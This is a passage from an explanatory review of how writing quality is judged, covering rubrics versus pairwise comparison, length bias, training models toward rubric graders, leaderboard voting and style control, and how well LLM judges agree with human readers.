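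The researchers produced the three levels of quality by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to be "excellent," "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience helped choose this method and found the differences realistic. Claude wrote 50 versions of each document at each level so that the results wouldn't depend on a single draft.

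The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level, and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task, and the comparisons did not allow ties. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
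|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The correlation of 0.908 overstates how accurate individual lawyers were. Each task's ranking combines the judgments of many lawyers, so a modest majority for the better document is enough to produce the right order. Individual choices were right only about two thirds of the time. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience did worse, at 55.7%, perhaps because they disagreed with the researchers about what makes a document excellent. Even so, rubric scores were barely better than chance. All eight LLM judges in the study also did better when comparing documents than when scoring them with a rubric.

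Much of the advantage may come from length. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and a typical "excellent" document was about twice as long as its "intermediate" counterpart. The researchers generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones, and twelve of the lawyers rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs with these replacements. They preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

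Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length with a simple model. Let *L* be the advantage that goes with being longer and *Q* the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points:

original preference = 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

preference after the reversal = 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *L* = 13.3, and adding them gives *Q* = 7.0. About two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent documents was therefore associated with length. The model predicts that lawyers would have picked the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents had been equally long. That isn't far above the 54.2% the rubrics achieved, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

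*L* may not be entirely bias. A longer legal analysis may cover an exception that a client would want to know about and that a shorter one omits. The new versions may also have differed from the old ones in more than length. But the experiment still weakens the case for comparison, because a grader who always picked the longer document would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly.

The rubrics also had problems. When the researchers compared lawyers' scores on single criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In a sample of five rubrics, most items were about completeness. If an item covers whether a memo mentions a filing deadline, two memos that both mention it get the same score on that item, even if only one explains what happens when the client misses the deadline.

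Penalties caused further trouble when GPT-5.4 used the rubrics. Excellent documents earned more points on average than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also had more deducted (3.0 against 1.9), so they finished slightly behind, with 7.3 points against 7.5. Longer documents probably gave the judge more to object to. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's scores put the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference for the lawyers.

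Other rubrics might have done better, so JudgmentBench doesn't settle which method is better in general. It does show that a rubric can fail to separate good work from adequate work even when experts write a separate list for each task and other experts review it. Someone choosing between two drafts will probably do better by comparing them directly, provided they are about the same length. The rubric is more useful afterwards, for explaining to the writer what is missing.

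### Training a model toward the rubric

Wu and colleagues used their trained judge, which they call the critic, both to choose training examples for two small models and to grade the results. They kept the better half of a set of 24,000 examples. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the original version of WritingBench from 6.35 to 8.49, above ChatGPT-4o's 8.16. The trained model also beat GPT-4o on the published version.

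The critic's selection contributed almost nothing to this gain, since the same Llama model scored 8.45 when trained on all 24,000 examples. Most of the gain came from the examples themselves. DeepSeek-R1 wrote them in the published version of the experiment, so the small model had learned to write like the original benchmark's leader.

Zhao and colleagues used rubrics much more directly. An LLM, Qwen3-32B, prepared rubrics for about 19,000 writing requests. For 15,000 of them it also wrote five responses each, and a small model learned to imitate the one with the highest rubric score. On the remaining 4,000 or so, the small model wrote several responses of its own. Qwen3-32B scored them, and the training reinforced the responses that beat the average for that request. The score was:

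reward = points earned on all criteria / points available

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.871 out of 1 on the published WritingBench, up from 0.713 before training. It outscored every large general model in the comparison, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, which scored 0.859.

How the rubrics were written made a large difference to the model trained with them. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.766 after training with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in one step, and 0.863 when Qwen3-32B first proposed and merged criteria. Both versions started from the same model and went through the same stages of training, so the different rubrics changed the model itself as well as its score.

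The comparison with Kimi K2 favors the small models, because they receive a rubric along with each request. These rubrics are separate from WritingBench's own criteria but will often overlap with them. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave other models rubric-based feedback on their drafts and let them revise. With rubrics from a small model trained to write them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.864, compared with 0.796 for its ordinary responses. This almost closed the gap with the best small model, without any extra training. A ranking that gives only some models a rubric therefore partly reflects which models received one.

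### Better writing or a better fit to the test

These gains could come from better writing or from a better fit to the grader, and the evidence points to some of each.

The best evidence for real improvement is that the gains carry over to other tests. Wu and colleagues' version of Llama rose from 3.12 to 4.65 on LongBench-Write, close to DeepSeek-R1's 4.79. They also trained a larger Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's output, and its EQ-Bench score rose from 48.2 to 82.5. A model that had only learned to suit WritingBench's critic model would not have gained that much on other tests. But the Qwen model scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on WritingBench's literature briefs (8.66 against 8.55) and lower on EQ-Bench (82.5 against 85.0), which is consistent with slight overfitting to WritingBench.

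Ren and colleagues avoided quality criteria by training a reward model to prefer responses to a full brief over responses to the same brief with some requirements removed. They then used it to train several language models to write. Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.4 points out of 100 on WritingBench and 2.1 on LongBench-Write. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's LongBench-Write score for breadth and depth rose from 70.0 to 76.3, but coherence fell from 94.4 to 92.7 and clarity from 92.1 to 90.6. Its total rose by 0.6. Whether its writing improved depends on whether the reader wants more material or an easier read.

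The results for Writer-R1 on HelloBench, which uses different criteria and a different judge, are the best evidence of fitting.

| Model | WritingBench | HelloBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.681 | 0.641 |
| Writer-R1-4B | 0.863 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.713 | 0.682 |
| Writer-R1-8B | 0.871 | 0.733 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.802 | 0.713 |
| WritingBench-7B | 0.744 | 0.636 |

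Both trained models improved on HelloBench, but only about a third as much as on WritingBench. The smaller one easily beat LongWriter-Zero on WritingBench but lost to it on HelloBench, and its score for summaries fell from 0.736 to 0.685. The model in the last row, apparently one of the small ones that Wu and colleagues trained, scored higher than both untrained Qwen3 models on WritingBench but lower than both on HelloBench. The two tests have different scales and tasks, so somewhat smaller gains on HelloBench would not be surprising, but the changes in ranking are harder to explain that way.

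WritingBench's critic also has weaknesses that training could exploit. Ren and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 briefs with five requirements, then the same briefs with one, two, three and four of them removed. They asked various graders to rank the five responses, and the correct order ran from the response to the fullest brief to the response to the barest. People got the exact order in 79.4% of cases. A grader that appears to be WritingBench's critic did so in 42.7%, compared with 60.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, the general model from which Wu and colleagues built their critic. Training the critic to mark writing seems to have made it worse at detecting unmet requirements. The test is imperfect because a response can meet a requirement by luck, but a model could probably score well with this critic while ignoring part of the brief.

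Zhao and colleagues had four experts score anonymous responses. The experts gave the 8-billion-parameter model 0.741 after training, compared with 0.592 before training and 0.684 for LongWriter-Zero. Four other LLM judges also ranked the trained model first. These results are good evidence that the improvement isn't a quirk of one judge. But the experts used the same criteria and scale as the LLM judges, so we can't tell from their scores whether a reader without those criteria would notice any improvement.

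The small models probably write better than they did before training. The claim that they write better than ChatGPT-4o or Kimi K2 is much weaker, because it relies on graders and criteria similar to those used to train them.

A better test would use two rubrics, one of which might reward coverage and depth, and the other economy and a distinctive voice. Researchers would train one copy of a small model on each rubric, with the same requests and the same amount of training. They would give new briefs to four models: the two trained copies, the untrained original, and a strong general model. None would see a rubric, and all would write to the same length. Graders would score every response under both rubrics, and readers who had seen neither rubric would choose between responses without knowing which model wrote them.

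If training improves writing in general, both copies should beat the original under both rubrics, and readers should prefer them too. If training mostly fits a model to its rubric, each copy should do well only under its own, and readers should see little difference from the original. A result in between would show how much of the gain readers notice. Length must be held constant, because JudgmentBench's lawyers judged the same excellent documents differently when the weaker ones were longer.

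## How experts, crowds and ordinary readers grade differently

The result of such a test would also depend on who the readers were. People who grade without a rubric still have views about what matters, and researchers were measuring how much those views differ long before language models existed.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 people grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They chose from nine grades, and the researchers left the grading uncontrolled to see how far opinions differed.

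The 53 readers disagreed a great deal. They gave 94% of the papers seven, eight or nine different grades, and no paper fewer than five. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because one eccentric reader is enough to add another grade to a paper's list. The median correlation between two readers avoids that problem, and it was only 0.31, so a typical reader's grades predict about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in another's.

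Diederich and colleagues looked for a pattern in the disagreement using factor analysis, which uses the correlations between every pair of readers (1,378 pairs here) to find groups whose grades rise and fall together. They found substantial agreement on general merit, plus five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) reports that the five schools valued ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and "flavor," roughly the writer's personality on the page.

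These schools did not simply correspond to the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so a tester who hires five lawyers can't assume that they share a taste. The schools also left more than half of the variation in grades unexplained. That variation came from random error or from preferences unique to one reader.

Critics have called the study reductive, and Haswell was once among them. Diederich later built a weighted scale of eight criteria, which researchers used to score essays for more than two decades. Haswell defends Diederich by arguing that he disliked single marks and meant the scale to give teachers a shared vocabulary when they disagreed about a paper. In one earlier plan, Diederich wanted schools to replace single marks with a "Profile Index" of 97 items.

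### Experts who agree

Other research has found much closer agreement. The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed consensual assessment, a method in which people with experience in a field judge creative work independently and without a rubric. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites Amabile's 1982 paper as evidence that expert readers agree closely when they rank prose and poetry.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Amabile's judges know the same field, while Diederich and colleagues deliberately mixed six professions. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had also found more agreement among more uniform readers. They analyzed the marks of 20 readers on 38 essays and found one large general factor, along with three weak groups that they thought might be due to chance.

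It also matters whether "agreement" refers to two readers or to a whole panel. Studies that use Amabile's method usually report the reliability of the panel's average, meaning how well it would match the average of another panel of the same size. If *r* is the typical correlation between two readers and *k* is the number of readers on the panel, then:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

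With the 1961 figure of 0.31, a panel of ten would have a reliability of 0.82. Most researchers would call that good agreement, although any two of the ten might disagree badly about a particular essay.

Thompson notes in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality* that English teachers consistently agree when they sort papers quickly by general impression, but that researchers still don't know which qualities the teachers' judgments depend on.

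### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) directly compared what experts and the public want from a language model. They recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate programs in creative writing and paid them to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

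The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and made a separate version of the model for each. GPT-4o first described what happens in every passage of the books, and the new version learned to turn each description back into the author's words. The researchers left out the original passages they had based the test on.

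The 28 writers and a second group of 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States read the human and AI excerpts side by side without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The second group was recruited through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Both groups chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer in style to the original author.

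Chakrabarty and colleagues report the answers as odds ratios, which divide the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If *p* is the chance of picking the AI excerpt, then:

odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [(1 − *p*) / *p*] = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]²

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the AI. Because of the squaring, the ratios look more lopsided than the readers' choices were. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers picked the AI excerpt about 74% of the time, or a little under three to one. The table gives each odds ratio with the matching percentage.

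| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, closer in style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted AI, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, closer in style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, better written | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When judging writing quality before fine-tuning, the trained writers clearly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers preferred the AI's by a smaller margin. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's, the general readers more strongly.

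The trained writers seem to have been reacting to habits typical of AI prose. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the more machine-like a text scored, the less the trained writers liked it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers barely minded such text. Part of the two groups' disagreement over human and machine writing therefore came from their different tolerance for cliché.

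The second round also differed from the first in using only GPT-4o and only the 30 living authors. The models are old, and the excerpts were too short to test a plot. The human writers were imitating someone else's voice, which is not how most of them would choose to write. None of this explains the gap between the two groups of readers, because both judged the same excerpts.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the reasons readers gave. Its data appear to come from the same experiment, with 131 general readers instead of 516, so it isn't independent confirmation. Every judge had to write two to five sentences about each choice and point to passages in the excerpts. General readers mostly wrote about flow, organization and clarity, and often preferred a text because it was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, a character's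 inner life, imagery and syntax.

The trained writers' standards were less settled than this suggests. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after the experiment and told them they had sometimes preferred the AI writing. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question the criteria they had used.

Ordinary readers also differ among themselves in this way. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) had participants compare human and LLM-written stories and judge which was more enjoyable and which was kitschier. They preferred the LLM's story 67% of the time, but they meant different things by "kitsch," and some counted it against a story while others counted it in its favor. Among those who understood kitsch as bad art, 91% enjoyed the LLM's story more if they thought the human story was kitschier, and only 29% did if they thought the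 LLM's was. Among those who associated kitsch with fluency, the share who enjoyed the LLM's story more rose from 52% to 80% when they judged it kitschier.

### Voting by the public

Public leaderboards rely on votes from volunteers, who on Arena also write the prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, so outsiders can see what people ask for. How long voters spend reading is poorly documented, but they have less reason to read closely than the trained writers, who were paid $75 for every ten quality comparisons and had to justify each choice.

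SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard from the data-labeling company Scale AI, collects votes from the company's own network of contributors. They get free access to expensive models in an ordinary chat program, which occasionally shows them a second response to compare. Voting is unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), and users can skip it. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the voters' median age is 31, 89% have a college degree, and about 60% had voted three times or fewer. Most of their prompts are everyday questions, chat or requests for text, and 12% are for coding.

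A third kind of public judgment comes from people who read for pleasure. Fein and colleagues collected stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts and vote for the stories they like. In the 50 pairs the researchers read closely, the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, and many losers were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors didn't generally distinguish the losers, so these readers would have had little in common with the 1961 readers who cared about mechanics. They also favored longer stories, which won in 65% of pairs before the researchers corrected for length.

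### Length and formatting

Voters on chatbot leaderboards also prefer longer responses. On Showdown, a response 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a way to separate this preference from the rest of a model's rating. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* calls it style control. To the usual gap in strength between the two models, it adds terms for differences in presentation:

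chance that the left response wins = σ(strength of left model − strength of right model + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 50%. The four *z*s measure how the two responses differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how much one of these features influences voters. Software chooses the strengths and γs that together best fit all the votes. A model that wins mainly by writing at length loses part of its rating, because the length term accounts for those wins.

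The *z* for length starts from this fraction, which the software then rescales:

length difference = (length of left − length of right) / (length of left + length of right)

Dividing by the combined length keeps the comparison proportional. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its γ was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in rescaled length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. That equals about 43 rating points, as much as the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's creative-writing list in November 2026. Today's voters may care more or less about length than those of 2024 did.

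The overall ranking changed noticeably when LMSYS applied the correction.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had shared sixth place ended up fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. Controlling for formatting alone changed some ranks more than controlling for length did, even though the formatting coefficients (γ) are small. One reason is that long responses tend to contain more lists. If the formula leaves out length, the coefficient for lists includes part of length's effect and rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

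LMSYS acknowledges that the correction can't tell padding from substance, the same difficulty as with the long legal documents in JudgmentBench.

LMSYS wanted to know which model gives the best answers regardless of presentation, but choosing the right length and layout is part of writing well. Headers help in a tender document but would be out of place in a condolence note. The formula gives headers a single average value across all the requests it covers, so it can't reward a model for using them only where they help. Style control makes a ranking less vulnerable to voters who are easily impressed by length and formatting, but the ranking isn't necessarily a better measure of prose quality.

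Arena later extended the method to tone with *Sentiment Control*, which adds the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The site still maintained style-controlled results for text in 2026. When the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the downloadable dataset lacked a Gemini model from the site's top ten, the person in charge updated the dataset by hand.

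Showdown corrects for length and formatting in much the same way, and also for loading time. Voters preferred responses that took longer to appear, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. With all three corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

### Rankings by age, region and language

Scale AI knows more about its voters than Arena does about its anonymous visitors, so it can rank models separately for different groups. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) reports the first results. ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, tied for first with Claude among those aged 18 to 30, and tied for first with Claude and Gemini among those over 50. ChatGPT also led in Europe. It tied for first with Claude on the other continents, and Gemini shared the lead with them in Africa and Oceania. Gemini did better with people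 who didn't use English than with those who did.

Some of these differences may have nothing to do with taste. Showdown's technical report defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are clearly ahead of it, meaning that their margins of error don't overlap with its own. A group with fewer voters has wider margins, so more models will tie for first place even if the group's preferences match everyone else's. The groups in which Gemini joined the tie are all small. Africa and Oceania have the fewest voters of any continents, with 8.6% and 2.1% of the total, and only 7.4% of voters are 55 or older.

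The language result is harder to dismiss in this way, because more than a third of users write in a language other than English. But it could reflect Gemini's skill in those languages more than a difference in what their speakers value. The age and region results have a similar problem, since a student and a retired engineer probably ask for different things. To isolate taste, Scale AI would have to show different groups the same responses to the same briefs.

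*HUMAINE*, a leaderboard run by Prolific, compared several demographic groups and found that age was the largest source of disagreement. Its participants chose an overall winner fairly easily but often declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety.

These group rankings are a reason to ask who voted, but none of them is specifically about writing, so they are weak evidence about which model a particular group would prefer for a letter or a story.

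### Private tests and published scores

Arena's results also depend on which models its voters see. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about two million contests and 243 models and found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work for Cohere, which also submits models to Arena.

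Testing many versions of a model can raise its published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each version's rating depends partly on which voters happened to see it. If a company tests 27 identical versions and publishes the highest score, that score is higher than the others only by luck.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this effect is small. LMArena calculates that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also objects that the paper's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the amount of luck themselves. The reply is convincing about the long run, but scores on Arena's creative-writing list are so close that 11 points could lift a model several places in the weeks around its release, when most of the publicity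 happens.

LMArena denies having favored any company. It says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI.

The two sides also disagreed about how much voting data each company receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it. LMArena objected that they had put the share for open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of that dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

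In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests on a test called ArenaHard. When 70% of the training data came from Arena, it won 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react. It does suggest that a company can train a model to suit the kind of request people make on Arena.

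A company's 27 versions usually aren't identical, and the winner may have won because its style suits Arena's voters. Fresh votes from similar voters won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is reasonable for a general chatbot, but the selection is less useful to a publisher whose editors have different tastes.

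In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was customized to optimize for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the downloadable version so that voters could judge the model other people would use.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and to limit each company to about three versions at a time. LMArena agreed to smaller changes. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. It also planned to show more clearly which models it had retired. It would still publish results only for publicly available models, so unsuccessful versions would stay private.

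### Noise and taste

Two readers may choose different texts because one of them was tired or skipped a paragraph, or because they want different things from writing. More graders help only with the first kind of disagreement, since careless mistakes tend to cancel out as votes accumulate. In the imitation experiment, individual trained writers judged the human excerpt better than the prompted AI's about 73% of the time. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon took the majority verdict of three writers, the human excerpt won 82.7% of the time.

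Lasting differences in taste don't cancel out. On the same question, 27% of the trained writers' choices and 57% of the general readers' went to the AI. If trained writers make up a share *w* of the voters, then:

AI's share of the vote (%) = 27 × *w* + 57 × (1 − *w*)

The AI wins with 54% of the vote when one in ten voters is a trained writer, but loses with 42% when five in ten are. The result changes when trained writers make up a little under a quarter of the voters. Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to 1, but it doesn't change *w*, the share of trained writers, so it only measures more precisely what that particular mixture of people prefers.

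The New York Times ran a much larger comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took its blind quiz and that 54% preferred the AI passages. With so many readers, random error is well under one percentage point. But we can't tell from this figure whether the other 46% consistently prefer human prose or might just as easily have chosen the AI passages.

Low agreement is also ambiguous. After correction for chance, the general readers in the imitation experiment agreed at only 0.08 on which prompted excerpt was better written, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. The general readers may have read carelessly, or they may have wanted different things. A tester could find out by giving the same people the same pairs again a few weeks later. Readers with settled tastes would repeat their choices more often than readers who were guessing.

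If the researchers had averaged the grades of the 53 readers of 1961, they would have produced a very repeatable ranking. Its reliability, by the formula for panels, would have been about 0.96, so another 53 people from the same professions would have put the essays in nearly the same order. But one group of readers would still have thought that a student with original ideas and terrible spelling deserved a high grade, and another group would have thought the grade should be low.

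## What changes when a language model does the grading

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two language models score 2,000 responses, and they estimate that human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. LLM judges also don't get tired or skip paragraphs, so they avoid some of the noise in human grading. But an LLM judge applies the same preferences to every comparison, whether or not readers share them.

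### What the judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary chat model with a grading prompt. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains the two texts, labeled A and B, a list of criteria and the required answer format. Fein and colleagues, who built LitBench from stories and votes on a Reddit forum, wrote one prompt that lists imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight. The judge has to reply with a short comparison and then the letter of the better story, and software records only the letter.

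When the software finds no verdict in the judge's response, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) records "no preference". With DeepSeek-R1-32B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, this happened to 8% to 40% of the marks, depending on the setup. A tie can therefore mean that the judge rated the texts equally or that it did not follow the required format.

A standard reward model writes nothing. It reads one text and returns a number, and the text with the higher number wins. Its developers train it on pairs for which they already know the readers' choice, using the same function σ that Arena uses for its ratings:

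chance that readers prefer A = σ(A's number − B's number)

Training adjusts the model until this formula gives high probabilities to the texts that readers chose. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them more like LLM judges with special training.

### Agreement with Reddit's voters

LitBench has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. The winner of each pair is the story with more forum upvotes. Votes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues restricted which pairs they used. Both stories in a pair had at least ten upvotes, and the counts differed by at least 25%. The winner was always the later post, so it couldn't have won just by being online longer. The researchers also balanced the lengths so that a grader gains nothing by always picking the longer story. The test stories date from 2023 or later, and the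 training stories are older.

| Grader | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
| Best reward models trained on LitBench | 78% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The best trained model has only 8 billion parameters, the same size as the Llama model that scored 58% without training. On this test, training on the voters' choices improved accuracy more than using a much larger model did.

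The training seems to have fitted the reward model to the taste of one forum, though. Fein and colleagues also tried their best reward model on five other writing tests, which consist largely of LLM-written text and edited drafts. It scored 67% on a test of style imitation and between 47% and 54% on the other four. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Forty-six people then compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, without knowing which was which. They preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, which is weak for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64.

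### Agreement with trained annotators

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test built to measure taste separately from competence. Twenty language models wrote responses to briefs in 51 categories, from poems and film reviews to product manuals. Software removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the brief. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 means formulaic, 2 means competent but predictable, and 3 means good enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the test if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least a point. The test contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

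The 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, and four standard reward models averaged 52.7%. Both averages are close to the 50% expected from chance, but the results behind them vary widely.

| Grader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4, LLM judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, LLM judge | 49.3% | 52.0% |
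| o3, LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| RM-R1 Qwen 7B, reasoning reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek 14B, reasoning reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek 7B, reasoning reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |

Something other than reasoning must explain much of the best model's 81.8% score. Ying and colleagues cite that score, which one model achieved in one language, to support their conclusion that graders need to reason before they judge taste. But another reasoning reward model of the same size did little better than chance, and the LLM judges that reasoned at length were no more accurate than the others. On LitBench, adding reasoning to a trained reward model lowered agreement to 72%.

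The average for standard reward models is also questionable. One of the four, AceMath, comes from a project to improve mathematical reasoning, so it is not surprising that it judges poetry poorly. Its English scores are also identical to another model's in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

### Why the two tests disagree

DeepSeek-R1's choices matched those of Reddit's voters on 71% of story pairs in one test, but matched the annotators' choices on only 40.8% of the English fiction pairs in the other. The Chinese texts and the product manuals therefore can't explain the gap between the tests.

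The pairs probably explain much of the difference. People wrote the LitBench stories, and some of the losing ones are confusing or hard to finish. A judge that recognizes incompetent writing will get those pairs right. In WritingPreferenceBench, language models wrote both texts and software had already removed the obvious failures, so recognizing incompetent writing helps much less.

The two tests also measure different people's preferences. A Reddit score adds up the votes of anyone who liked the story. The English half of WritingPreferenceBench relies on four annotators who had eight hours of training in what to call formulaic. LLM judges may favor the tidy, predictable writing that the annotators' scale rates low. If so, they would do worse than chance on some pairs, as DeepSeek-R1 did on fiction.

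Fein and colleagues also gave their judges more help by writing six prompts, testing them on 500 training pairs and keeping the most accurate prompt for each family of models. In three of the six prompts, the judge had to predict which story would get more upvotes, which is a different task from deciding which is better written.

Length doesn't seem to explain the judges' low accuracy. Ying and colleagues describe their pairs as matched for length, but the winning English responses averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long winners account for much of the difference. Still, any judge that favored longer responses should have scored higher as a result, and the average judge did barely better than chance.

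Accuracy in WritingPreferenceBench also varied greatly by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poems but only 35% of English scripts. The percentages imply only 25 pairs of poems and 23 pairs of scripts, so the gap between one judge's two scores could be partly luck. But 13 of the 14 judges fell below 50% on scripts, and together they averaged 32%, so they evidently shared a preference that the annotators didn't have.

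Newer judges have done much better under some conditions. In *RAVEL*, GPT-5.2 agreed with experts on about nine pairs in ten. Without a reference text, however, its agreement on pieces written from scratch was close to the WritingPreferenceBench average. Most creative-writing rankings have no reference text for the judge to use.

### A judge that liked metaphors

EQ-Bench's creative-writing test uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its judge, according to Surge AI. The model was the best untrained judge on LitBench, but Surge says it agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time, which would be worse than chance. Surge, which sells human evaluation, doesn't say how many pairs it checked, and "as little as" suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results.

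Surge's examples are more informative than its percentage. In one, the overwritten Rita Mae Brown imitation won seven of the judge's nine criteria, with 28 plus signs, while the other story won two, with three plus signs.

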